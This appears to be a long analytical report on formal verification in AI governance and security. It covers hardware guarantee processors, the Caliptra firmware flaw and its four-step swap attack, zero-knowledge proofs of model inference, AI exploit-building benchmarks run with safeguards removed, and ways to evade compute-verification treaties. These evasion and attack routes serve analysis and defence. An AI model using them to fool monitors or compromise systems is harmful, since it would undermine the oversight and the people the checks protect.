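An agreement that only required reporting would leave out the last step, blocking work. Blocking is harder because the guarantee processor has to control the data, not just observe it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an "interlock" design in which the AI chip's data has to pass through the guarantee processor. They also discuss two other options, adding hardware to finished chips and changing only the firmware. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a device. New firmware could reach chips already in use, but the guarantee would then depend on those chips' existing security.

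### What both sides have to trust

An inspector in one country can rely on a signed record from a chip in another only if several parts work correctly. Engineers could prove something useful about each part.

| Part | What it does | What a proof could establish | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Checks the firmware at startup and signs reports with a secret key | It never outputs the key or signs a false report | Reading the key out of the chip with laboratory equipment |
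| Guarantee processor | Runs the rule-checking code | Its circuits follow the published instruction standard | Changes made in the factory |
| Firmware | Controls the chip and moves its data | No data gets round the rule check | Hardware functions missing from the model |
| Update process | Installs new firmware and rules | Only versions that all parties have signed can run | Theft of the signing keys |
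| Cryptographic protocol | Lets an inspector check a claim without seeing secrets | Forging a report would require breaking a standard method such as a hash function | A weakness in that standard method |
| Rule logic | Decides whether work may go ahead | The count is right and approved work stays within the limit | Whether the limit achieves what the parties wanted |

The rule logic is probably the easiest to verify because it can be very short, but short programs can still have bugs. A 64-bit counter of operations wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach in about five hours. Trying to prove that the counter always equals the true total would expose this bug.

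Even with a proof of the corrected counter, a developer could divide one training run among several groups of chips, each under the limit, and combine the results. The negotiators would have to foresee this and write a rule against it.

Writing formal proofs can also reveal errors in experts' claims about cryptographic protocols. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct Labs, whose SP1 Hypercube had the faulty jump instruction, used Claude to write Lean proofs about the company's own mathematics. The work uncovered an error in 30 dense pages. The company had claimed that one protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that it leaks nothing to a verifier who follows the rules, but it was only statistically zero-knowledge, so it could leak a tiny amount.

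### The flaw in Caliptra's update process

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips. Its specification, from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, requires the chip to record hashes, or fingerprints, of its startup code in Caliptra, which signs a report of them. An inspector can compare these hashes with those of the firmware that both sides of a treaty approved.

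In December 2026 Anthropic published a study of AI bug-finding, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), that also covered macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler. An AI model reviewing Caliptra's source code had found a flaw that could let the root of trust run firmware it hadn't verified, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. A public record from August, OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), probably describes the same flaw. The attacker must already control the firmware of another small processor on the chip, and the attack then goes like this:

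1. The attacker gives Caliptra the address of a new firmware file in unprotected memory, and Caliptra fails to check that the address is an approved one.
2. Caliptra checks the file, which is genuine.
3. The attacker changes the file before Caliptra loads it.
4. Caliptra loads and runs the altered file, but its reports still contain the fingerprint of the genuine one.

An inspector abroad would see nothing wrong. OSV lists the severity as medium, partly because the attacker needs extensive prior access. That rating is less reassuring under a treaty, where the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who fully controls the building and the machines.

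The theorem that rules out this attack is short:

fingerprint(firmware that runs) = fingerprint(firmware in the report)

The theorem must hold whatever the rest of the chip does between checking the file and loading it. A proof that assumed the file couldn't change in that time would have succeeded despite the flaw. One way to make the theorem true is to copy the file into private memory first, then check and run the copy.

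Caliptra's developers had fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic published its study. But the faulty code was in read-only memory, which manufacturers normally set permanently when they make a chip, so the fix may help only new chips. Updates to ordinary firmware are also slow. In *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), Anthropic describes a flaw in the open-source project behind most server firmware and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

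Microsoft had earlier hired NCC Group to review Caliptra 0.9, as the firm's *Public Report* (2023) explains, but the August record concerns version 2.1. Human reviewers have to look again at each new version. A machine can recheck a proof instead, though someone may have to repair the proof first.

### A processor core with a proof

The best sign that engineers could verify a guarantee processor comes from CHERIoT-Ibex, a 32-bit RISC-V processor core. Microsoft created it by adding memory protection to Ibex, a core from the non-profit lowRISC. lowRISC (2025) announced that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had proved that the core matches the formal specification of its instructions:

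for every sequence of instructions, memory operations(core) = memory operations(specification)

The CHERIoT-Ibex proof covers any number of steps. The researchers first proved simple properties of the core and then used them to prove more complicated ones. Chip designers more often use bounded proofs, which cover only a limited number of steps, so a proof covering 50 steps would miss a fault that first appears on step 1,000.

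lowRISC also published a version of the proof for the ordinary Ibex, the main processor in another open root of trust, OpenTitan. So verification is already feasible for cores of the size that a root of trust uses. The AI chip is far larger, but nobody would need to verify all of it if the interlock really controlled all its data. The chip could then be as untrustworthy as the AI system behind a gatekeeper.

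The theorem covers memory operations but not power use, which can reveal a secret key. The specification is written in the same modelling language as the official RISC-V model, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich later found a bug. The checking tool could be a bigger problem for a treaty. The researchers used Jasper, a commercial product from Cadence, and a rival government that distrusts Jasper can't check the result with its own small checker, as it could with a Lean proof.

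### Proving which model wrote a reply

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip at all can ask for a cryptographic proof that it ran a program correctly. This proof covers a single run, whereas a Lean proof covers every input to the program. A cryptographic proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing else about the run. Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), where a program adds two secret 32-bit numbers and publishes the answer, 5. Anyone can confirm that the program ran correctly without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or 6 and 4,294,967,295, whose sum wraps round to 5.

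FlashProve applies the same idea to a language model. Anthropic released it on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a fingerprint F of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. The proof shows that

there are weights W such that fingerprint(W) = F, and the model with weights W gives this reply to this prompt

The team proved three properties of the protocol in Lean:

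- Completeness: a verifier accepts every honest proof.
- Soundness: nobody can realistically produce an acceptable proof of a false claim.
- Zero-knowledge: the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

FlashProve, running on one Nvidia H100 chip, proved about 110 tokens a second in tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds, but it proves requests in batches that take nearly four minutes each.

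Producing a proof still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with standard software, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a normal conversation contains. The start-up Attestable claims its system can handle about 16,000, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but Infobae notes that the company hasn't published its code.

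#### Which code the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++. The Lean proofs establish that the slow one accepts only the statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one gave the same result on every test, but nobody has proved that it always will. The slow one is fast enough for an inspector who checks a few hundred replies a day.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and that somebody has to compare them by hand. Nobody has verified the program that produces the proofs either. A bug there shouldn't make the verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the provider's weights. Companies and governments would care about that because they would be giving proofs to competitors.

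*Sable* (2026) describes another system for proving what a language model computed. Its main proof isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

### From single replies to a treaty

Proving every reply at 72 times the usual cost would be impractical, but an inspector can choose replies at random. If they ask for proofs of 1 request in 1,000, the extra GPU time is

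72 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2%

Suppose the operator handles a million requests and lies about 1% of them, claiming that an approved model answered when the chips were doing something else. The chance that the inspector's sample misses all 10,000 lies is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

The operator must commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspector will choose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system based on this principle. Network taps copy the data that passes between machines, and both sides keep fingerprints of it. Computers with no outside connection then rerun a random sample of the work and compare the results. Rerunning a request takes about as much compute as the original, far less than FlashProve needs, but the secret weights must be loaded onto the isolated computers. The paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they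 mature.

With the same design, each side has to trust only small devices that compute fingerprints, compare them and control what information leaves. These devices would be good targets for verification because each has one simple job.

Work that the operator never records is harder to catch. Even a proof of every declared reply would not reveal work done on undeclared chips. Inspectors also need to know how many chips there are and how much work each could have done. Researchers at a 2026 workshop discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation used in training, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

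#### Allowing inference but not training

One possible agreement would let monitored chips run approved models but not train new ones. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) supports work on checking compliance with this kind of agreement, which she calls inference-only verification, but warns against relying mainly on it. She contrasts it with checking that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue.

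Reinforcement learning is one reason for caution. The model's many attempts at a problem are ordinary inference, and only the later update to its parameters would look like training. A country could run the attempts openly on monitored chips, with a valid proof for each, and update the parameters on a smaller hidden set of chips. Inspectors would have to check both which model was run and what the inference was for.

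Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest auditing how companies divide their computing power. Each company would log every job's GPU-hours, model and purpose. In their example, research to make AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20% under a slowdown. They concede that the basic method isn't robust enough against cheating, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, it is small next to a fall of 46 percentage points. But at a company with a million chips, it would still allow hidden research equal to the full-time work of 60,000 chips.

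### Tampering, factories and chips already sold

A proof about a chip's design doesn't cover physical tampering by the chip's owner. If a government's laboratory extracted the secret key from one chip, it could sign any report in that chip's name. Giving each chip its own key limits the damage to that chip. Inspectors could then open a random sample of chips. If the owner had tampered with 1% of its chips, examining 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided the tampering left a mark.

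Intel researchers analyse five such hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025 in *Breaking the Root of Trust*. In one category, an attacker forges microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, and can gain lasting control. Some of the flaws undermined confidential computing, which is meant to protect data even from the machine's owner. Intel traces the root causes to the surrounding hardware, not the confidential-computing firmware, so a proof about that firmware alone would not have prevented these flaws.

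Factories raise a similar problem. The Caliptra specification explicitly leaves out how manufacturers turn the design into silicon. A country that depends on its rival's chips, or on a factory in its rival's sphere of influence, would have to confirm that the finished chips match the verified design. Cutting open samples and photographing the circuits could help, but a small change among billions of transistors would be hard to spot.

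A government with enough old chips could ignore the limit on its new ones. Running at 40% of full speed, 100,000 old chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Inspectors would have to find the old chips, but they could then put network taps around them without changing them, which is a good reason not to wait for new hardware.

### Whether a rival would accept the proof

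Proofs are useful between rivals because neither side has to believe the other. A Chinese agency could check an American company's Lean proof with a kernel that its own engineers wrote, and keep that kernel secret so that nobody could search it for bugs to exploit. These precautions matter more in a treaty than in mathematics. Kumar's false proof got past two kernels in July, and an intelligence service that found another such bug would have good reason not to report it.

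Both sides would still have to agree on the definitions, including what counts as training. Their experts could read the definitions together, since these don't have to contain secrets. That would be slow, but faster than inspecting every line of the software.

False alarms could do more damage than missed cheating. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Most providers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that eWeek examined the technical documentation and found that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest operator using ordinary software could therefore appear to be cheating. The parties would have to require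 the whole-number version or accept looser checks that leave more room for cheating.

A treaty could start before these tools are ready, but it would be more disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, thinks an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which might make governments more willing to sign.

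## Whether verified defences arrive before AI-driven cyberattacks

Attackers can already use AI to break into computers. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to gain access or control) and reach a machine with that flaw. A defender who wants to prove that software doesn't have the flaw has more to do, and AI has sped up some parts of that work much more than others.

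| Stage | Who does the work | Effect of AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: find a flaw | AI, with little guidance | Large |
| Attack: build an exploit | AI, best with the leading models | Large |
| Attack: get through a network | AI agents | Large in simulations without human defenders |
| Defence: write the specification | People, sometimes starting from existing tests | Moderate |
| Defence: prove the code | AI agents | Large |
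| Defence: merge the result into the project | The software's maintainers | Small |
| Defence: release it | Vendors, sometimes with regulators | Small |
| Defence: install it | The owners of the machines | Small |

### From a flaw to a working attack

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries (Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*). Two months later the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the general public. It instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their own software first (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that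 let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it.

The bigger change was in building exploits. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in 2, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Every attempt started from a known crash, and Anthropic had removed the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. Nobody had independently repeated the test.

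The security researchers Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley got a similar result on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control on 21, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the next best model, did so on 2 (Tech Times' *Anthropic's Most Dangerous Model Was Accessed Without Authorization on Day One* (2026)). Mythos Preview scored almost as well without human guidance.

Two cases give an idea of how quickly a flaw can be turned into a working exploit. Researchers at the security firm Calif found two flaws in macOS on 25 April and, with Mythos Preview's help, had a working exploit on 1 May. The exploit got past a memory protection that Apple had spent five years building. Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into full control of the machine in under a day, for less than $2,000.

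The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tested them on the last stage of an attack. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. On 1 December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

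AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Attackers are using AI outside simulations too. Galois describes an attempt, aided by Claude and GPT models, to break into the water system that serves more than five million people in the Monterrey area of Mexico. The attempt shows intent, but it's much weaker evidence about skill than the AISI test.

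### Thousands of reports and a few hundred fixes

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws first, but then they have to fix them. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software, and Help Net Security reported its counts as of May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
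| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. But the number of unfixed flaws had grown from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if no more reports arrived.

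The two columns aren't perfectly comparable. The November figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, which exaggerates the growth. But *About this dashboard* (2026) says Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals, and the May figures could still contain some, which would understate the growth. The backlog also includes real bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix and reports that no outside firm has checked, some of which will be false alarms.

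Security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that nobody could judge Mythos without knowing its false-alarm rate (Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*). The outside firms have since confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. This only partly answers his objection, because the firms reviewed a selection that favoured serious findings, and about 28,000 candidates had neither been through that review nor reached a maintainer. The models also overrate the severity of flaws. Of the eight flaws that Mythos rated critical and that had official identifiers by May, independent scoring rated only one critical.

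Anthropic says human triage is the limit on how many flaws it can report, and some projects have asked it to hold back new reports until they have dealt with earlier ones. Getting better at finding bugs won't help much with this. In a July survey by the security company Echo, 37% of more than 80 US security leaders said their biggest obstacle was finding more flaws than they could fix.

Organisations whose staff control their own systems do much better. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*. Two UK government pilots found and fixed over 1,000 in government systems (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Both figures are self-reported, but they suggest that the delay is worst for open-source projects with few maintainers.

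### What a proof attempt reveals

The place where a proof attempt fails often marks a real flaw, as we saw, so proof skill helps people who hunt for bugs too. The December 2026 study in which Anthropic reported the Caliptra flaw compared four ways to find logic bugs, which occur when software breaks a rule that its developers often left unstated. Its researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, including the database SQLite and two compression libraries. In some trials they also told the model which rule the code broke. The model had three runs per bug, and it found a bug if it produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. Help Net Security gives the results:

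| Method | Found when told the rule | Found from the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with symbols in place of values | 13, of which the tool itself confirmed 2 | 0 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 1 | 0 |

An informal correctness proof is an argument in words that the code always obeys a rule. No proof assistant checks it.

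The model's success depended heavily on knowing the rule. This gives defenders a reason to write specifications even if they never finish a formal proof, since a model can check the code against any written rule. But an attacker who reads a published specification gets the same help, so a team that publishes one long before checking its code may help attackers more than itself. Once the team has proved that the code follows the rule, the rule no longer helps an attacker, at least within the limits of the proof. For software that follows a public standard, both sides have many of the rules from the start.

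The benchmark is small, and the models may remember some of the answers. Opus 5 and later models could recall 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed by the end of 2024 without seeing any code. The nine bugs that no model recalled are a better test. By code review alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

The researchers also used informal proofs to look for new bugs, and found more than 100 in the eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs from users are safe to run inside the Linux kernel. They found several dozen in the Rust compiler, one of which let entirely safe Rust code read memory that the program had already freed. So the tools that defenders count on for memory safety need checking too. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports using an AI model to find confirmed bugs in Rocq, Verus, Kani and the solver Z3 that could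 make them accept false claims.

Formal proofs reveal bugs as well. In October Anthropic and the start-up Theorem described a project on 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). They avoided much of the work of writing specifications by starting from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which watch for crashes. Claude turned each test into a theorem of roughly this form:

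for every input x that meets the stated conditions, the test program doesn't crash on x

Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, the functions through which data reaches a library, and Rocq checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines (RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer that kept its inputs to a few kilobytes would never have triggered it.

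This is the best evidence that verification can keep up with AI bug-finding, because it covers many existing libraries and needs little from their developers. But the theorems don't cover wrong answers that cause no crash, and they apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Most servers and phones use other processors, so their owners benefit from the repaired source code but run machine code that the proofs don't cover.

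### How long a flaw stays open

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once a maintainer releases a fix, and the company notes that a release doesn't guarantee that the fix will be widely installed. Some fixes also take a long time to appear. In mid-May, about two weeks after Calif had its macOS exploit, Apple had not yet shipped a fix. Server firmware can take months to update. Updates to medical devices may need a regulator's approval, and some operators would rather tolerate an attack than interrupt a system that has to keep running.

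Suppose a million devices run a program with a newly discovered flaw. An attacker has an exploit after 6 days, as in the macOS case. The other figures are assumptions. The maintainer releases a fix on day 36, 90% of owners install it after an average of 30 days, and 10% never do. The exposure over the first year, counted in days on which a device is open to attack, is:

- waiting for the fix: 1,000,000 × 30 = 30 million device-days
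- waiting for owners to install it: 900,000 × 30 = 27 million
- devices that never get it: 100,000 × 329 = 32.9 million

The total exposure is about 90 million device-days. If AI made the attacker ready on day 1 instead of day 6, the total would rise to about 95 million. If AI helped the maintainer release the fix on day 6, as soon as the exploit existed, the total would fall by only 30%, to about 63 million, because most of the exposure comes from slow installation and from devices that nobody updates.

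A proof about existing software doesn't avoid these delays, since the verified version has to reach users as an update too. Its advantage appears when flaws keep turning up. Suppose attackers find one new flaw a month, and each stays open on a typical updated device for two months. The average number of open flaws on that device is then

1 a month × 2 months = 2

If maintainers released every fix immediately, each flaw would stay open for one month, and the average number of open flaws would be 1. A proof of memory safety that ruled out 70% of the flaws would alone reduce the average to 0.6, and both measures together would reduce it to 0.3. A device that never gets updates would have 12 open flaws after a year, however quickly maintainers released fixes.

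Until verified defences arrive, keeping software flaws secret offers less protection than it used to. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* passes on a report from the trade in software flaws that when one seller finds a new flaw, about a dozen others find it within a day or two, using the same freely available models. The author heard this third-hand, so it deserves little weight on its own. But if it's even roughly right, a maintainer who keeps a flaw secret for a month while preparing a fix should assume that attackers know about it for most of that time.

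### The defenders' advantages

Defenders can check their code before anyone else can run it. The most encouraging example is curl, a data-transfer program used on a very large number of devices. Its developers had used several AI tools for 8 to 10 months before Mythos Preview examined the code, and had removed two or three hundred bugs. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one, of low severity (etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he thinks all modern AI models are good at finding such bugs.

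This supports the view, shared by Mozilla and Buterin, that defenders can find and fix all the discoverable bugs without formally proving their code correct. But curl has an unusually thorough security programme, and a better model may find bugs that Mythos Preview missed. In the December study, newer models kept finding more bugs.

Defenders can also get the best models first. This gave them a large head start in building exploits, where Mythos Preview did far better than GPT-5.5, but a smaller one in finding flaws, if Stenberg is right about ordinary models. The head start also shrinks quickly. GPT-6 Astra broke through AISI's hardest network within eight months of the Glasswing announcement, and Anthropic has already had to deal with unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

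New code is more likely than old code to be verified before AI-driven attacks arrive, because an AI system can write the program and its proof together. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. The verified Lean version of zlib supports his view, since fuzzers found bugs only outside the proved code. But attackers will usually target old code, which will stay in use for many years. Translating it into safer languages also takes time, and some organisations won't adopt verified versions whatever the price.

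The third advantage is that the same parser or encryption library may run inside thousands of products, so a single proof can help all of them. One of the libraries in Anthropic's proof work was libexpat, which reads the widely used XML file format, and Claude found a vulnerability in it during that work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposes verifying such shared components first, with a limit of 200,000 lines and a plan for getting users to adopt the verified code.

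But a network built from secure components can still be insecure. In a separate study of 25 open-source projects, Anthropic found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted but whose effects its documentation didn't explain. Some of them switched off security controls (TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*). One had disabled a check of users' identity certificates and gone unnoticed for 21 years. A proof that a library never writes outside its memory wouldn't have stopped an intruder from exploiting this.

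### Measures that work sooner

Isolating a system requires neither a proof nor knowledge of any particular flaw. An organisation can take a system off the internet today, and Haigh advises doing so with old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Isolation is the only measure here that helps the 100,000 devices in the example that never get a fix. Developers can do something similar inside a program by limiting which code a stranger can reach. OpenSSH, the standard software for remote logins, let unauthenticated users reach 4,500 lines of experimental encryption code that its default settings had turned off. After Anthropic reported this, the developers released a version that put about 20% of the code out of strangers' reach. That protects against every flaw in those lines, including undiscovered ones.

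Isolation has drawbacks, since many systems need a connection to do their job. It can also fail. Zero Energy had strong security controls, and the models still got through. Isolation is only as reliable as the sandbox or firewall that enforces it.

AI-assisted patching works within weeks on existing code, and Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours. Patching suits flaws that defenders can find, but attackers can learn from each fix where the flaw was. Because exploits cost under $2,000, attackers can then target everyone who hasn't updated.

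Fuzzing is cheap and can run all day, but it mostly finds crashes, so the logic bugs in the December study were a hard test for it. It can also miss crashes. Automated tests had run one faulty line in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview later found. Reading the code can miss bugs too. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a colour-conversion program that checks whether an image's format matches its colour space. An AI agent judged the check sound, but it had missed a special "any format" value that skips the comparison and could let a malicious file through. The two methods are worth combining because they miss different bugs.

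Proof methods can also be used to find bugs. Amazon Web Services says its Project C2, which uses automated reasoning, has found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects (iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*). The user supplies a link to the code and a sentence or two about the kind of bug to look for. This takes much less effort than verifying a whole program and produces results sooner.

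For most organisations, it makes sense to isolate and patch systems first. Proofs are worth waiting for in small, widely shared components that change slowly, especially those that enforce isolation. Maintainers are already thousands of fixes behind, so I expect attackers to keep the advantage in most other software for at least the next few years.

### Measurements that would show who is ahead

Software makers could publish the share of devices that have installed each security fix after 1, 7, 30 and 365 days. These figures would replace the assumed ones in the example and show whether faster fixing or faster installation would help more. Software makers could also compare them with the number of days between a fix's release and the first attack that exploits the flaw.

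Researchers could test whether a program runs out of serious flaws by scanning the same version with each new leading model and counting the flaws that earlier models missed. If the count falls towards zero, as curl's experience suggests it might, patching may be enough for that program. If each model finds as many new flaws as the last, the case for proofs is much stronger.

Anthropic and Theorem could track their 123 libraries for a year and count how many projects merged the repairs, how many kept the proofs working as the code changed, and how many later flaws fell within what the theorems covered. Tracking a matching set of unverified libraries would show how many flaws to expect without proofs.

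AISI could run its network tests once with ordinary software and once with verified versions of the components that control access and isolation, and include human defenders in some runs. If the models got through just as quickly both times, the weak points would be in settings and permissions, and proofs about the components would have done little to slow the attacks.

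## Whether verification matures before AI research is automated

AI companies now use agents like those that proved theorems about xv6 to do research on AI itself. If this speeds up research enough, new models will arrive faster than people can build safeguards for them. Whether verification can help in time depends on which of these milestones it has reached by then:

- **Proofs for selected components.** Teams reached this in 2026, with Signal's protocol, a small operating system and parts of several encryption libraries.
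- **A verified software stack.** AI laboratories and critical services would run their systems on proved operating systems, sandboxes and permission checks. So far only pieces of such a stack exist.
- **Guarantees for AI systems acting in the open world.** A gatekeeper would approve an agent's actions using a world model that people have good reason to trust. Today this looks feasible only for narrow, well-understood systems.

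### How much of the research AI does

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the next goal is to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would also set its own research questions.

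The intern still needs a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update shows that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole gain. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

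According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, though some researchers had developed ideas with the company's coding agent.

Inc. Russia reports that the share of Anthropic's research tasks in which Claude does most of the work under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic measures this itself, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

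### Whether progress has doubled

Agents can do more tasks without making AI progress much faster, because the remaining tasks may limit the overall pace. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

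METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI.

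There are good reasons for caution about the speed-up. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check it.

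OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for leading models since late 2024, well short of a doubling. Anthropic has probably come close to doubling its pace on tasks that are easy to grade, but the evidence for a similar speedup across the industry is much weaker.

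### The forecasts beside the milestones

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems developing their own successors with little or no human help. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's figures, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to have almost fully automated it by the end of that year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress within a year or two (Christiano 2026, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

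Others see more obstacles to faster AI progress. AISI told the UK prime minister on 30 November that progress could speed up substantially in 2027, but called this conjecture. It warned that shortages of computing power or new data could hinder progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey published in September, found that existing studies had not established reliably accelerating self-improvement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports that experts at a 2025 workshop also disagreed about how far automation could go.

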